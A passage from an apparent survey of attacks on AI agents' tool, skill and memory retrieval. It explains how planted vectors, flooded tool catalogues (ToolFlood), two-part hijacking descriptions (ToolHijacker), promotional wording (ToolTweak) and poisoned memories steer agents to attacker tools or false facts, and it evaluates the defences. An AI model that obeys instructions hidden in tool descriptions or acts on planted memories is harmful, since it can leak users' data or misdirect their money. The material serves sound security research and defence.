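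Li's test suits a hierarchy unusually well, because the groups were clearly different and every request belonged to just one. The scoring also accepted only one of "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which were in the same group, although a user would presumably accept any of them. The gain may therefore partly reflect how well the model picks the designated answer from a short list of near-synonyms.

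Requests that span several categories are harder for a hierarchy. If the model picks the wrong category, it can't reach the right entry, and if it picks only one when the task needs tools from three, it can't find the full set. This fits Zhang's AppWorld results, in which choosing a server and then a tool never found a complete set, while browsing a hierarchy freely did much better but took more than 30 model calls per request.

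## How planted entries fill the search results

Agents have missed the right entry even in stores that nobody had tampered with. An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose, because the search ranks entries only by similarity.

A planted entry that imitates one query is retrieved for little else, so to mislead many users, planted entries have to be close to many different queries at once.

### Why some entries turn up everywhere

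A hub is an entry that appears in the results of unusually many different queries. Hubs can form without an attacker. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. Each point has a list of exactly k neighbours, so the average count is always k. A point that appears in hundreds of lists therefore takes places from others that appear in few or none.

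Researchers generated 10,000 random points, listed each point's five nearest neighbours, and counted how often each point appeared in the other points' lists. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero when the counts spread evenly around the average and rises when a few points have very high counts. For normally distributed points, skewness was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness also tended to rise with dimension (rank correlation 0.62), though less steeply than in the random data.

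Hubs tend to be near the centre of the data because points there are closer, on average, to the other entries. Suppose the $d$ numbers in each embedding are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from an entry to the centre then averages $d$, while the squared distance between two entries averages $2d$ because both deviate from the centre.

In three dimensions, the average squared distance is 3 from an entry to the centre and 6 between two entries, but distances vary so much that many entries have a neighbour closer than the centre. In 768 dimensions, the averages are 768 and 1,536, and the squared distance between two entries has a standard deviation of only about 78. A neighbour as close as the centre would be almost ten standard deviations below the average, so a point at the exact centre would be the nearest neighbour of practically every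 entry, even in a very large store.

Few real entries are near the centre, so natural hubs are only a little closer to it than other entries. A hub can also be the nearest entry to a query without being similar to it. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that such a hub can still be far from everything.

Natural hubs can be extreme in text search too. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test in which 6,980 queries each returned ten results from a set of 100,000 web passages. With one method of condensing a passage into an embedding, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared, and the other 2,550 or so filled all 69,800 places, an average of 27 each. At least 30 per cent of the passages would have been absent in any case, because there were fewer places than passages.

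A deliberately built hub can match far more queries than a natural one. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested a search that matches captions to 5,000 images. They altered an image slightly to move its embedding towards the average embedding of 100 sample captions. The altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels almost invisibly but can only change text word by word, so this result doesn't show that a readable tool description could do the same. A hub this broad also stands out. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a normal document is expected to appear in the results for 2 to 5 per cent of queries, and a hub for 20 to 50 per cent or more.

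### Vectors planted near the centre

In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve by planting embeddings directly, without writing text that produces them. Their Black-Hole attack places vectors near the centre of the stored ones, where there are hardly any real entries.

Planting vectors at a single centre doesn't work very well, because real embeddings form many groups by subject. When planted vectors equalled 1 per cent of the store, those at the overall centre took about 30 per cent of the top-ten places. Li and colleagues therefore divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 groups and planted vectors at the centre of each. The table shows the results for three document collections, with the range across three embedding models.

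| Collection | Queries with a planted vector in the top ten | Share of all top-ten places taken |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90–94% | 68–77% |
| Natural Questions | 70–80% | 47–58% |
| MSMARCO | 46–72% | 30–55% |

The highest attack success rate, 94.4 per cent, was on HotpotQA with the embedding model BGE. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least one planted vector appears in the top ten results, so this rate measures retrieval rather than damage to answers. In a separate test, the attack lowered a question-answering system's score on HotpotQA from 51.8 to 37.0 out of 100, and its score on MuSiQue, a harder set, from 23.2 to 7.5.

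Poisoning MSMARCO at a rate of 1 per cent requires roughly 90,000 planted vectors, because the collection has about nine million documents. At a tenth of that rate, the attack took 41 per cent of the places in the search results on HotpotQA and 15 to 17 per cent on the other two collections. These figures are for the embedding model most vulnerable to the attack.

The attacker doesn't need to see the whole store. The attack still took 62 per cent of the places on HotpotQA when it used a tenth of the stored vectors, though it took only 19 per cent on MSMARCO. Li and colleagues also tried an attacker who couldn't read the store but knew its embedding model. This attacker collected queries from other public data sets and planted vectors at the centres of those queries. The method took more than 30 per cent of the places on 10 of 14 collections. It beat the attack that used the store's own vectors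 on several collections, including HotpotQA, where it took 93 per cent.

It can do better because questions and documents are worded differently, so their embeddings lie in somewhat different regions. A vector planted among questions is closer to a new question than most documents are. The method did badly on the four collections where queries and documents have similar embeddings, such as Quora, where both are questions. Tool stores may be vulnerable because requests share few words with the documentation of the right tools, but Li and colleagues did not test any.

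All these results depend on an attacker who can insert vectors directly. Someone who publishes a tool or skill normally supplies text, and the store's indexing program computes the embedding. To use the Black-Hole attack, the publisher would have to find text that the model places near a centre. Those regions are empty, which suggests that ordinary text seldom lands there.

The attack is more realistic against a team that downloads documents with ready-made embeddings. Li and colleagues planted vectors in three such public collections, and between 94 and 99 per cent of queries then returned at least one planted vector. An intruder with write access to the database could also use the attack. Recomputing the embeddings from the text would remove the planted vectors, but this takes a lot of computation for a large store.

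Adjusting the embeddings to suppress hubs takes less computation, but it harms ordinary searches. The best of three methods subtracts the average embedding from every vector and rescales the result. On HotpotQA, it cut planted entries' share of the search results from 77 to 1.7 per cent, but the search then found only 59 per cent of the entries it should have.

### Filling every place in the list

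*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attack that needs only text. The attacker publishes tools whose names and descriptions are close to many likely requests, aiming to fill every place in the top-k results, which the paper calls top-k domination. Earlier attacks on tool choice tried to make one planted tool more attractive than the legitimate tools beside it, whereas ToolFlood tries to push the legitimate tools out of the results.

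The attacker starts with a set of example requests, $Q$, and can publish at most $B$ tools. A planted tool covers a request if the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, is no more than a threshold $\delta$. For a set $M$ of planted tools, the number that cover request $q$ is

$$N(q;M)=\sum_{m\in M}\mathbf{1}\left[d(q,m)\le\delta\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the set that gives

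$$\max_{M}\;\sum_{q\in Q}\min\{r,\,N(q;M)\}\qquad\text{with } |M|\le B$$

Here $r$ is the number of places to fill for each request, normally $k$. Because of the minimum, covering a request with more than $r$ planted tools does not raise the score, so the attacker gains more by covering other requests.

An invented example shows how few planted entries can fill the search results. Suppose the agent sees the top three tools, and the attacker expects five kinds of request. The table marks which of these requests each of four planted tools covers.

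| Request | W | X | Y | Z | Times covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type up an interview | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Subtitle a lecture | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Write minutes from a recorded meeting | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 3 |
| Find a quotation in a podcast | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| Turn a voicemail into a note | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |

The five lists have 15 places. Writing a separate tool for each place would take 15, but four are enough if most of them cover four requests each. With only W, X and Y, the objective would reach 12 out of 15. The first two lists would be full of planted tools, and the other three would each have one place left for a legitimate tool.

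Even when planted tools cover a request three times, a legitimate tool may be closer and take a place in the list. In the journalist's search, speech-to-text had a similarity of 0.95, or a distance of 0.05. Planted tools at a distance of 0.2 would be within a threshold of 0.3 but would rank below speech-to-text. Planted tools fill the whole list only if the k-th closest of them is closer than the closest legitimate tool.

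In practice, legitimate tools are often far from the request. Across the ten tasks that Jawad and Brunel tested, the average distance from a request to the nearest legitimate tool was between 0.36 and 0.54. The poor match between requests and tool documentation therefore makes the right tool hard to find and also makes it easier for planted tools to be closer to the request. With a stricter (lower) threshold, the attack fills the list more reliably but needs more planted tools. At a threshold of 0.6, it used 16 tools and filled the list for 14 per cent of requests, and at 0.2 it used 282 and filled the list for 94 per cent.

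Once planted tools fill the list, the agent can only call one of them or call none, and if it calls none, the user's task still fails. A better model, a warning in its instructions or a filter on the retrieved descriptions can keep the agent from calling a planted tool, but cannot bring back a tool that the search left out. Models rarely declined to choose a tool in these tests. GPT-4o did so for 7.0 per cent of requests under attack, compared with 2.0 per cent before the attack.

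### What ToolFlood achieved

Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on ToolBench's catalogue of 11,759 tools, with an agent that saw the top five search results. They generated 150 requests for each of ten tasks, such as validating email addresses or checking air quality. They used 100 of each task's requests as examples for the attack and the other 50 to test it. An attack succeeded if the agent chose a planted tool.

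With an average of 145 planted tools, or 1.2 per cent of the catalogue, planted tools filled the whole list for 91 per cent of test requests. The attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 95.0 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 96.1 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Planting 200 tools that were not aimed at particular requests succeeded no more than 1 per cent of the time.

The 1.2 per cent seems to cover only the tools needed to capture one task. Jawad and Brunel averaged their results over the ten tasks, and a rival attack that writes one tool for each example request used 100 tools, which matches the 100 examples for a single task. Capturing all ten tasks separately would then take about 1,450 tools, or 12 per cent of the catalogue, unless some tools served several tasks.

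A much smaller attack can still often mislead the agent. Five planted tools, the fewest that could fill a list of five, filled it for 31 per cent of requests, but the agent chose a planted tool for 64 per cent. With 25 planted tools, the figures were 81 and 93 per cent.

The figures for full domination are less certain than those for the agent's choice. In one set of results for GPT-4o-mini, with 30 planted tools and the same search model, domination was 84 per cent and attack success was 93 per cent. In a separate breakdown by task, apparently under the same conditions, the averages were 41 per cent and 79 per cent, with domination ranging from 16 per cent for financial requests to 72 per cent for air quality.

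The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the store uses. Jawad and Brunel built the attack with one model and tested it on others: Cohere's embed-english-v3, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and a version of BGE that Shi and colleagues had trained for tool retrieval. With 30 planted tools, attack success was between 89 and 96 per cent, and domination was between 69 and 87 per cent. Both were lowest, by a few points, on the BGE model. A small model with 22 million parameters was as useful for planning the attack as a large commercial one.

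A longer list makes domination harder. When the attacker prepared for a list of five and the agent saw ten, domination fell from 82 to 52 per cent and attack success from 92 to 80 per cent. Preparing for ten raised domination back to 82 per cent and attack success to 90 per cent, but the attacker needed 311 tools instead of 145.

Jawad and Brunel then tried six defences against 100 planted tools, using GPT-4o as the agent's model.

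| Defence | Agent chose a planted tool | Planted tools filled the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Lower scores for publishers with a poor reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher in the list | 41.4% | 0.0% |

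The filter for hidden instructions removed nothing, because the planted descriptions contain no instructions, only descriptions of plausible tools. Removing near-duplicates and reranking for variety both rely on planted tools resembling one another, but the coverage objective favours a varied set of planted tools. Reranking restored legitimate tools to many lists, but a planted tool often stayed first and the agent chose it.

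The reputation test gave every legitimate publisher a perfect score of 1 and the attacker 0.3. With the weights used, a planted tool's cosine similarity to the request had to be 0.3 higher than a legitimate tool's to overcome the penalty. Even so, the attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. A real system would also have to either give honest newcomers a low score or let attackers start with a higher one.

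Limiting each publisher to two tools worked best, but all the planted tools in the test came from a single account. An attacker with three accounts could again fill a list of five. Even with one account, the agent chose a planted tool for 41.4 per cent of requests when legitimate tools were in the list, so the outcome then depends on what makes the model choose a planted tool over a legitimate one.

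### What the attacker needs

ToolFlood assumes that the attacker knows what users are likely to ask. The example and test requests in these experiments came from the same generator and covered the same tasks, so the results don't show what happens when users ask for something the attacker didn't expect. Exact wording matters much less. When Jawad and Brunel paraphrased, lengthened or shortened the test requests, attack success stayed within two percentage points of the original 84.6 per cent. An attacker who wants to capture requests for transcription can easily think of a hundred examples, but the failure of untargeted planting suggests that entries based on those examples would do little to capture other requests.

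The attacker also has to publish dozens or hundreds of tools. Jawad and Brunel argue that this is realistic in open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry, Smithery and the GPT Store. They say publishers there need only something like a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name, and that the catalogues set no default limit on the number of entries and don't review them before they appear. They didn't test the attack on a live registry, where a sudden group of similar tools might draw complaints or be removed.

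An agent that searches only the tools its operator has connected, like the 58-tool setup Anthropic describes, won't find a tool planted in a registry unless someone installs it. ToolFlood threatens agents that search an open catalogue for new tools on their own, and operators who import a whole catalogue into their own store.

A catalogue that checks publishers' identities is harder to flood, and Jawad and Brunel don't claim that their results apply to one. But they note that an identity check doesn't control how closely a tool's description matches a request, and that attackers can hijack trusted accounts. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code. In May 2026, attackers took over the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages,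 all with valid proof of origin. Neither case involved tool search, but both show that attackers can publish under a verified publisher's name. If the catalogue also limits how many results each publisher can have, an attacker needs several such accounts to fill the list.

### Hubs in an agent's memory

Broad effects are harder for an attacker to achieve through memories than through tools, because one user's future questions are less predictable than the tasks people bring to a tool catalogue. *Hub-based memory poisoning* (Root, 2026), a master's thesis, tests an attack that doesn't require predicting those questions. The attacker can see the conversations already in the agent's memory and knows what type of memory system the agent uses and how it retrieves records. The attack selects a few of those conversations that are close to hubs, the regions from which many unrelated queries retrieve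 their results.

Root first measured how much damage the attack could do with vectors inserted directly, then tested a more realistic version that had to work through text. Root reports that the selected conversations appeared in the results of a wide range of later queries, displaced useful memories and made the agent's answers worse overall. This is early evidence from one small study. The attack also requires reading the stored history, which an outsider usually can't do, though someone who shares a memory store with other users might be able to.

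Making answers worse is also easier than making an agent do something specific. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) followed planted memories from storage to their effect on the agent's behaviour. In tests of the agent's actions, the planted memories succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of cases when the later request was close to the memory's subject, but in no more than 5 per cent when it was not. Those memories were not built as hubs, so a hub might appear in the results more often. But the models also ignored a memory more readily when it had little to do with the request. A memory hub can therefore do harm just by displacing a useful memory, but controlling the agent's actions probably still requires a memory that fits the request.

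## How a planted tool or skill gets chosen

Unless planted entries fill the whole list, it also contains legitimate tools that the model can choose instead. The model compares the tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, and the attacker wrote all of that text for the planted tool.

The attacker can use the text to make the planted entry look like a better match than it is, or to hide an instruction. For example, an attacker targeting the journalist's request might describe a cloud transcription service as the most accurate and private one available. A hidden instruction, such as an order to email a file, works only if the model treats that part of the description as a command. Tool descriptions seldom need to contain instructions, so a filter can look for them, but it can't tell a false claim of accuracy from a true one by the wording alone.

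### A description in two parts

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that splits a planted tool's description into two parts, one for retrieval and one for selection. The retrieval part describes the tool's function in words close to those of likely requests, so that the search returns it. The selection part makes the model choose the tool over the others retrieved.

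The attacker knows what kind of task to target but can't see the agent's tools, its search model, its language model or any real request. The attacker therefore builds an imitation of the agent from other models, invented requests and stand-in tools, and revises the planted tool's description until the imitation chooses that tool. One version of the attack revises whole sentences, and the other changes individual tokens.

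The researchers removed one part at a time to find out what each contributes. They used a single task in which GPT-4o chose from a list of five tools.

| Planted description | Sentence version, in top five | Sentence version, chosen | Token version, in top five | Token version, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% | 99% | 16% |

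With only the retrieval part, the planted tool always reached the list, but GPT-4o hardly ever chose it. A random choice among five tools would have picked it 20 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o evidently favoured the legitimate tools. With only the sentence version's selection part, the search often missed the planted tool, but GPT-4o chose it almost every time it appeared on the list.

The two parts have less distinct roles in the token version. Tuning had filled the selection part with information about the task, so it reached the list without the retrieval part, but GPT-4o chose it for only 16 per cent of requests. It presumably works well only alongside the retrieval part it was tuned with.

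Shi, Yuan and colleagues then tested eight models on two catalogues, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They chose seven tasks for each catalogue and wrote 100 requests per task. An attack succeeded if the model chose the planted tool. With the sentence version, GPT-4o chose the planted tool for 96 per cent of requests on MetaTool and 85 per cent on ToolBench, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it for 92 per cent on both. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, at 70 per cent. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

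The attack needs far fewer entries than one that fills the whole list. A single planted tool reached the top five for 95 to 97 per cent of requests on ToolBench. The choice of search model made little difference in a test of four models on one task. With each model, the planted tool was always in the top five, and GPT-4o chose it at least 95 per cent of the time.

Success depended on how closely the attacker's imitation matched the real agent. When the attacker had practised with lists of only two tools, success fell as the agent's list grew longer, by 16 points for the sentence version and 50 for the token version, because longer lists included more legitimate tools that competed with the planted one.

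The test also favoured the attacker by requiring the model to choose exactly one tool. The agents that Han and colleagues tested could ignore the list, and some often did. The experiment measured only which tool the model chose, not how often a planted tool would go on to do harm.

Descriptions that just ordered the model to choose the tool did much worse. With GPT-4o, five handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded on 0.4 to 32 per cent of requests, mainly because the search seldom returned the planted tools. In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) found that competition for retrieval cut the success of earlier injected skills by 87 to 97 per cent. They therefore designed their own attack to optimise skills for both routing and execution.

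The defences StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data, but they did little to stop ToolHijacker. The attack succeeded for 93 to 99.7 per cent of requests against StruQ's model and 87 to 97 per cent against SecAlign's. Shi, Yuan and colleagues explain that the planted descriptions contain only text about the task and the tool, with no obvious instructions.

They also tried to detect the 28 planted descriptions (seven for each version of the attack on each catalogue). Known-answer detection, which gives a model a trivial task alongside the suspect text and flags the text if the model fails the task, caught none. Perplexity detection, which looks for text that a language model finds improbable, caught one. Checking perplexity in short stretches caught six, five of them from the token version, whose wording is less natural.

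### Shifting use between equivalent tools

A publisher can gain an advantage over rivals without imitating an agent. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested only how wording affects the model's choice, leaving out the search. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting or detecting a text's language, they showed the model five suitable real tools in random order. If wording made no difference, each tool would receive about a fifth of the requests.

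The attacker in this test is an ordinary publisher who can see competing descriptions, a sample of requests and how often agents call each tool. A language model proposes a new name and description, measures the effect on 100 requests, and uses the result to write the next version, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared this method with adding a short stock passage to any tool's description that described the tool as effective, well maintained and widely trusted. They also tested a defence in which the agent's model rewrites every description in neutral language before choosing a tool.

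The table shows how often each model chose the promoted tool.

| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed passage | ToolTweak, rewritten | Fixed passage, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% | 49% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 90% | 33% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% | 27% | 20% |
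| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 61% | 34% | 33% |

The fixed passage beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, so an attacker can win most requests from some agents without searching for the best wording. But ToolTweak was harder to counter because it puts its bias into factual claims, which can survive a neutral rewrite. The fixed passage is almost entirely praise, which the rewrite can delete.

The rewrite also left names unchanged. In a separate test, Sneh and colleagues gave a model two tools that differed only in the number at the end of their names, and it chose them at very different rates. Some of ToolTweak's remaining advantage may therefore come from its new names. When the attacker tuned the text against an agent that used the rewrite, the promoted tool's share rose again, from 49 to 60 per cent with DeepSeek and from 34 to 47 per cent with Qwen.

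The ToolTweak figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of up to ten rounds. If the rounds varied only by chance, like separate samples of 100 requests, the best of ten would average about 26 per cent instead of 20. That could explain much of Llama's rise to 34 per cent, but not the larger gains.

Perplexity alone also failed to detect this attack. The promoted descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, but the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The promoted descriptions were usually much longer, and length and perplexity together separated most of them from the originals. A classifier that used both would also flag honest publishers who write long, polished descriptions.

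Promotion is hard to distinguish from attack because an honest publisher may also want a tool to sound appealing, as companies do when they write web pages to rank well in search engines. The harm to users depends on what the chosen tool does, but other publishers can lose income even if the tool works perfectly.

### Skills in a public registry

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) studied retrieval and selection using real skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. They downloaded the top 20 skills in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompt) and edited only SKILL.md, the required file in each skill's folder.

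For the retrieval test, the researchers added 20 tokens to each skill file, about 1 per cent of the average length, to bring its embedding closer to that of a search for the category. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86 per cent of cases. They then ranked each altered skill against the category's 20 skills.

| | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
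|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | about 15% | about 25% | about 50% |
| Text tuned on the same search model | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| Text tuned on a different model | 14–24% | 24–28% | 50–62% |

A skill ranked at random among 20 would reach the top ten half the time, so the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the top-three result, which is almost four times the rate expected by chance. The top-three result depends on the attacker being able to get scores from the registry's own search model. Text tuned on other models helped less. When the attacker could see only those models' scores, the altered skill did about as well as chance. When the attacker had full access to the models, the skill reached the top three 23 to 24 per cent of the time and the top ten 60 to 62 per cent. This comparison covers 20 prominent skills on one subject, so it doesn't show how an altered skill would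 rank among tens of thousands.

ClawHub also considers popularity. Saha and colleagues simulated its ranking by adding together a keyword score, an embedding score and a bonus for downloads:

$$\text{score}=\text{keywords}+\text{embedding}+0.08\,\log(1+\text{downloads})$$

If the logarithm is natural, a skill's first ten downloads add 0.19 to its score, and the next thousand add only 0.36. When the altered skills had 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, they beat the baseline in 74 per cent of cases. The researchers also made altered copies of the 50 newest skills, with no downloads. The copies won 94 per cent of the time at launch but only 40 per cent an hour later, presumably because the originals had collected some downloads by then. Counting downloads therefore gives established skills some protection, but it also puts honest new skills at a disadvantage.

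In the selection test, an agent chose between an original skill and a copy with one extra sentence in its description. The sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to use it, a claim that its publisher actively maintained it, or a claim that it was trustworthy. Four models made 2,000 choices each and chose the copy 77.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose it more than 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 also preferred it. Exaggerations and instructions to use the skill had the strongest effects.

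A rate of 77.6 per cent means the models chose the copy about 3.5 times as often as the original. If the copy had the same advantage over each of four rivals, the models would choose it from the list of five 46 per cent of the time. ToolTweak achieved similar rates with Gemini, Grok and Qwen, so the two studies may be measuring much the same preference despite their different percentages.

Both tests used tools or skills that did the same job, so the model had no functional reason to prefer one, and persuasive wording had its best chance of deciding the outcome. It is less clear how well such wording can overcome a real difference in quality. In ToolHijacker, models chose planted tools over legitimate ones that suited the request, which gives some indication, but its tests didn't measure how good any of the tools were.

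### Malicious and vulnerable skills in real registries

Attackers have already put harmful skills in public registries. Saha and colleagues cite two cases from OpenClaw. In the first, a news headline about a campaign called ClawHavoc reported 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. In the second, the security company Trend Micro reported skills that installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

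The same paper also gives figures for a broader range of problems. Snyk, another security company, audited skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and found critical issues in 13.4 per cent of them. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found vulnerabilities in 26.1 per cent of the skills it analysed. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as running downloaded code without checking it. It can be the result of carelessness, so neither percentage measures how many publishers meant to do harm.

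The highest figure Saha and colleagues mention, up to 47 per cent of ClawHub skills, combines malicious behaviour with other security problems. The share of deliberately harmful skills appears much smaller. The ClawHavoc count of 1,184 is just under 2 per cent of the about 64,000 skills ClawHub listed in May 2026. This comparison is rough because the count covers a single campaign, and the registry was growing quickly and may have been much smaller at the time of that campaign.

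Counts of malicious skills don't measure how often agents choose them. A malicious skill may rank low in search results and go unused, or people may install it themselves after reading its page. The counts therefore aren't evidence that attackers already use methods like ToolHijacker or ToolTweak on real registries.

### Keeping one tool's description from influencing another

A hidden instruction can work even if the agent never chooses the planted tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, give the example of an agent that has to transfer money. Its tools include one for backing up accounts, whose description tells the agent to email the account details to the attacker first. The agent never uses the backup tool, but it reads the description and calls the legitimate email tool.

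Their defence, Tool-Guard, checks each tool call before the agent makes it. It tests whether the call is a plausible next step towards what the user requested, and whether the details in the call, such as an email address, come from the user or from earlier results. Neither test uses the tools' descriptions, so text planted there can't directly influence the outcome.

If a tool call fails either check, Tool-Guard blocks it and puts the tool on a separate list. The model then plans the next step twice, once with only the tools on that list and once with only the others. In the example, the email tool goes on the list but the backup tool does not, so when the model plans with the email tool, its input no longer includes the instruction to send the account details. The model can still send an email if the user asked for one. If both plans produce a tool call, Tool-Guard picks one by a fixed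 rule or at random.

Shi and colleagues tested the Tool-Guard defence on AgentDojo after altering the descriptions of about 40 per cent of the tools. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending money to the attacker. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the success rate from 10.3 per cent to zero. Over five runs with the defence, the success rate averaged 0.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 1.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who knew the defence and repeatedly revised the descriptions succeeded at most 2.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4o-mini.

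Another test with GPT-4o separated the effect of the checks from the effect of planning twice.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks, with suspect tools hidden | 62.9% | 41.2% | 3.1% |

The checks alone stopped attacks just as well, but they also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. Separate planning restored much of the agent's ability to finish them. Attacks still interfered with ordinary work. In the repeated runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Tool-Guard completed 61.8 per cent of tasks without an attack and 38.2 per cent under attack, even though the attacker almost never succeeded.

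With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long. Average task time rose from 4 to 15 seconds for banking and from 12 to 40 seconds for travel. This overhead may be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but it is high for one that looks up the weather.

Tool-Guard was tested on tools that influence the use of other tools, not on tools that compete to do the same job. Its checks would probably not protect the journalist from a planted transcription service. The call should pass both checks because calling a transcription tool is a sensible response to her request and the recording is the file she supplied. A defense against this choice would need evidence about who runs the tool and where it sends the recording.

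### What a certified lower bound covers

A defence may pass a test against one fixed attack and fail once the attacker adapts. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, propose ToolCert, a method for measuring how well an agent chooses tools while an attacker keeps revising planted ones. It uses repeated trials to estimate the agent's minimum accuracy, with a stated level of confidence, but doesn't protect the agent.

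Each trial begins with a request and a pool of 300 tools. A language model plays the attacker and adds a limited number of tools to the pool. The search then returns ten candidates, the agent picks one, and a judge decides whether it meets the request. If it does, the attacker sees the choice, replaces the planted tools with new versions and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round.

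Suppose $x$ of $n$ independent trials succeed. The certified lower bound $p_L$ is the success rate at which a result at least this good would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The lower bound is about 40 per cent if 50 of 100 trials succeed and about 47 per cent if 500 of 1,000 do, because more trials leave less uncertainty. But 1,000 trials of ten rounds could require up to 10,000 choices by the agent, with a new set of planted tools for each.

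Yeon and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B. After one round of revision, the lower bound was below 20 per cent for attacks on retrieval and selection. After ten rounds, it was close to zero when the attacker made planted tools more appealing or crowded legitimate ones out of the list. The researchers also report that appealing planted tools succeeded almost every time within ten rounds, so the low bound for that attack is probably not just a result of too few trials.

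The ten-round rule makes the test strict. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly in each round would survive all ten in only 11 per cent of trials. The bound therefore measures how well an agent withstands an attacker who can try ten versions and needs only one to work, not how often users would get the wrong tool from a planted entry that stays the same.

To separate search failures from model failures, the researchers ran a version in which the correct tool was always on the list. Certified accuracy rose from 28 to 44 per cent. In the same version without an attack, accuracy was 98 per cent, so the model's choices account for a large part of the loss.

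They also report that crowding removed the correct tool from the list in 91 per cent of cases. That is surprising for the setting they describe, with five planted tools, because five additions to a list of ten can push out only tools that ranked sixth or lower. Either the correct tool usually ranked that low already, or the attacker could plant more than five tools in this test.

The certified bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Requests must come from the same distribution, the pool, search model and agent must be the same, and attackers must generate tools in the same way and within the same limits. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who writes more persuasive descriptions than the language model in the trials, adds more tools or has more rounds to improve them. The trials also use only requests that need a single tool, so they don't test planning over several steps.

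ToolCert assumes an attacker who can add new tools but can't alter existing ones. This excludes attackers who take over a trusted publisher's account, as happened on npm, and publishers who wait until people rely on a tool before making it harmful. Shi, Yuan and colleagues note that under the Model Context Protocol, a publisher can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it. An operator would then need to run the certification again, but might not know that anything had changed.

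## How false memories are stored, recalled and removed

Unlike someone who publishes a tool, an attacker who wants to plant a false memory usually has to get the agent to write it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent reads the email and saves the address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The user's request is harmless, and the email is no longer in the agent's context.

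### Four conditions and one overall rate

For this attack to work, the agent has to save the claim, the claim has to survive any summarising, a later search has to return it, and the model has to act on it. The overall success rate is the product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})=P(W)\cdot P(S\mid W)\cdot P(R\mid W,S)\cdot P(A\mid W,S,R)$$

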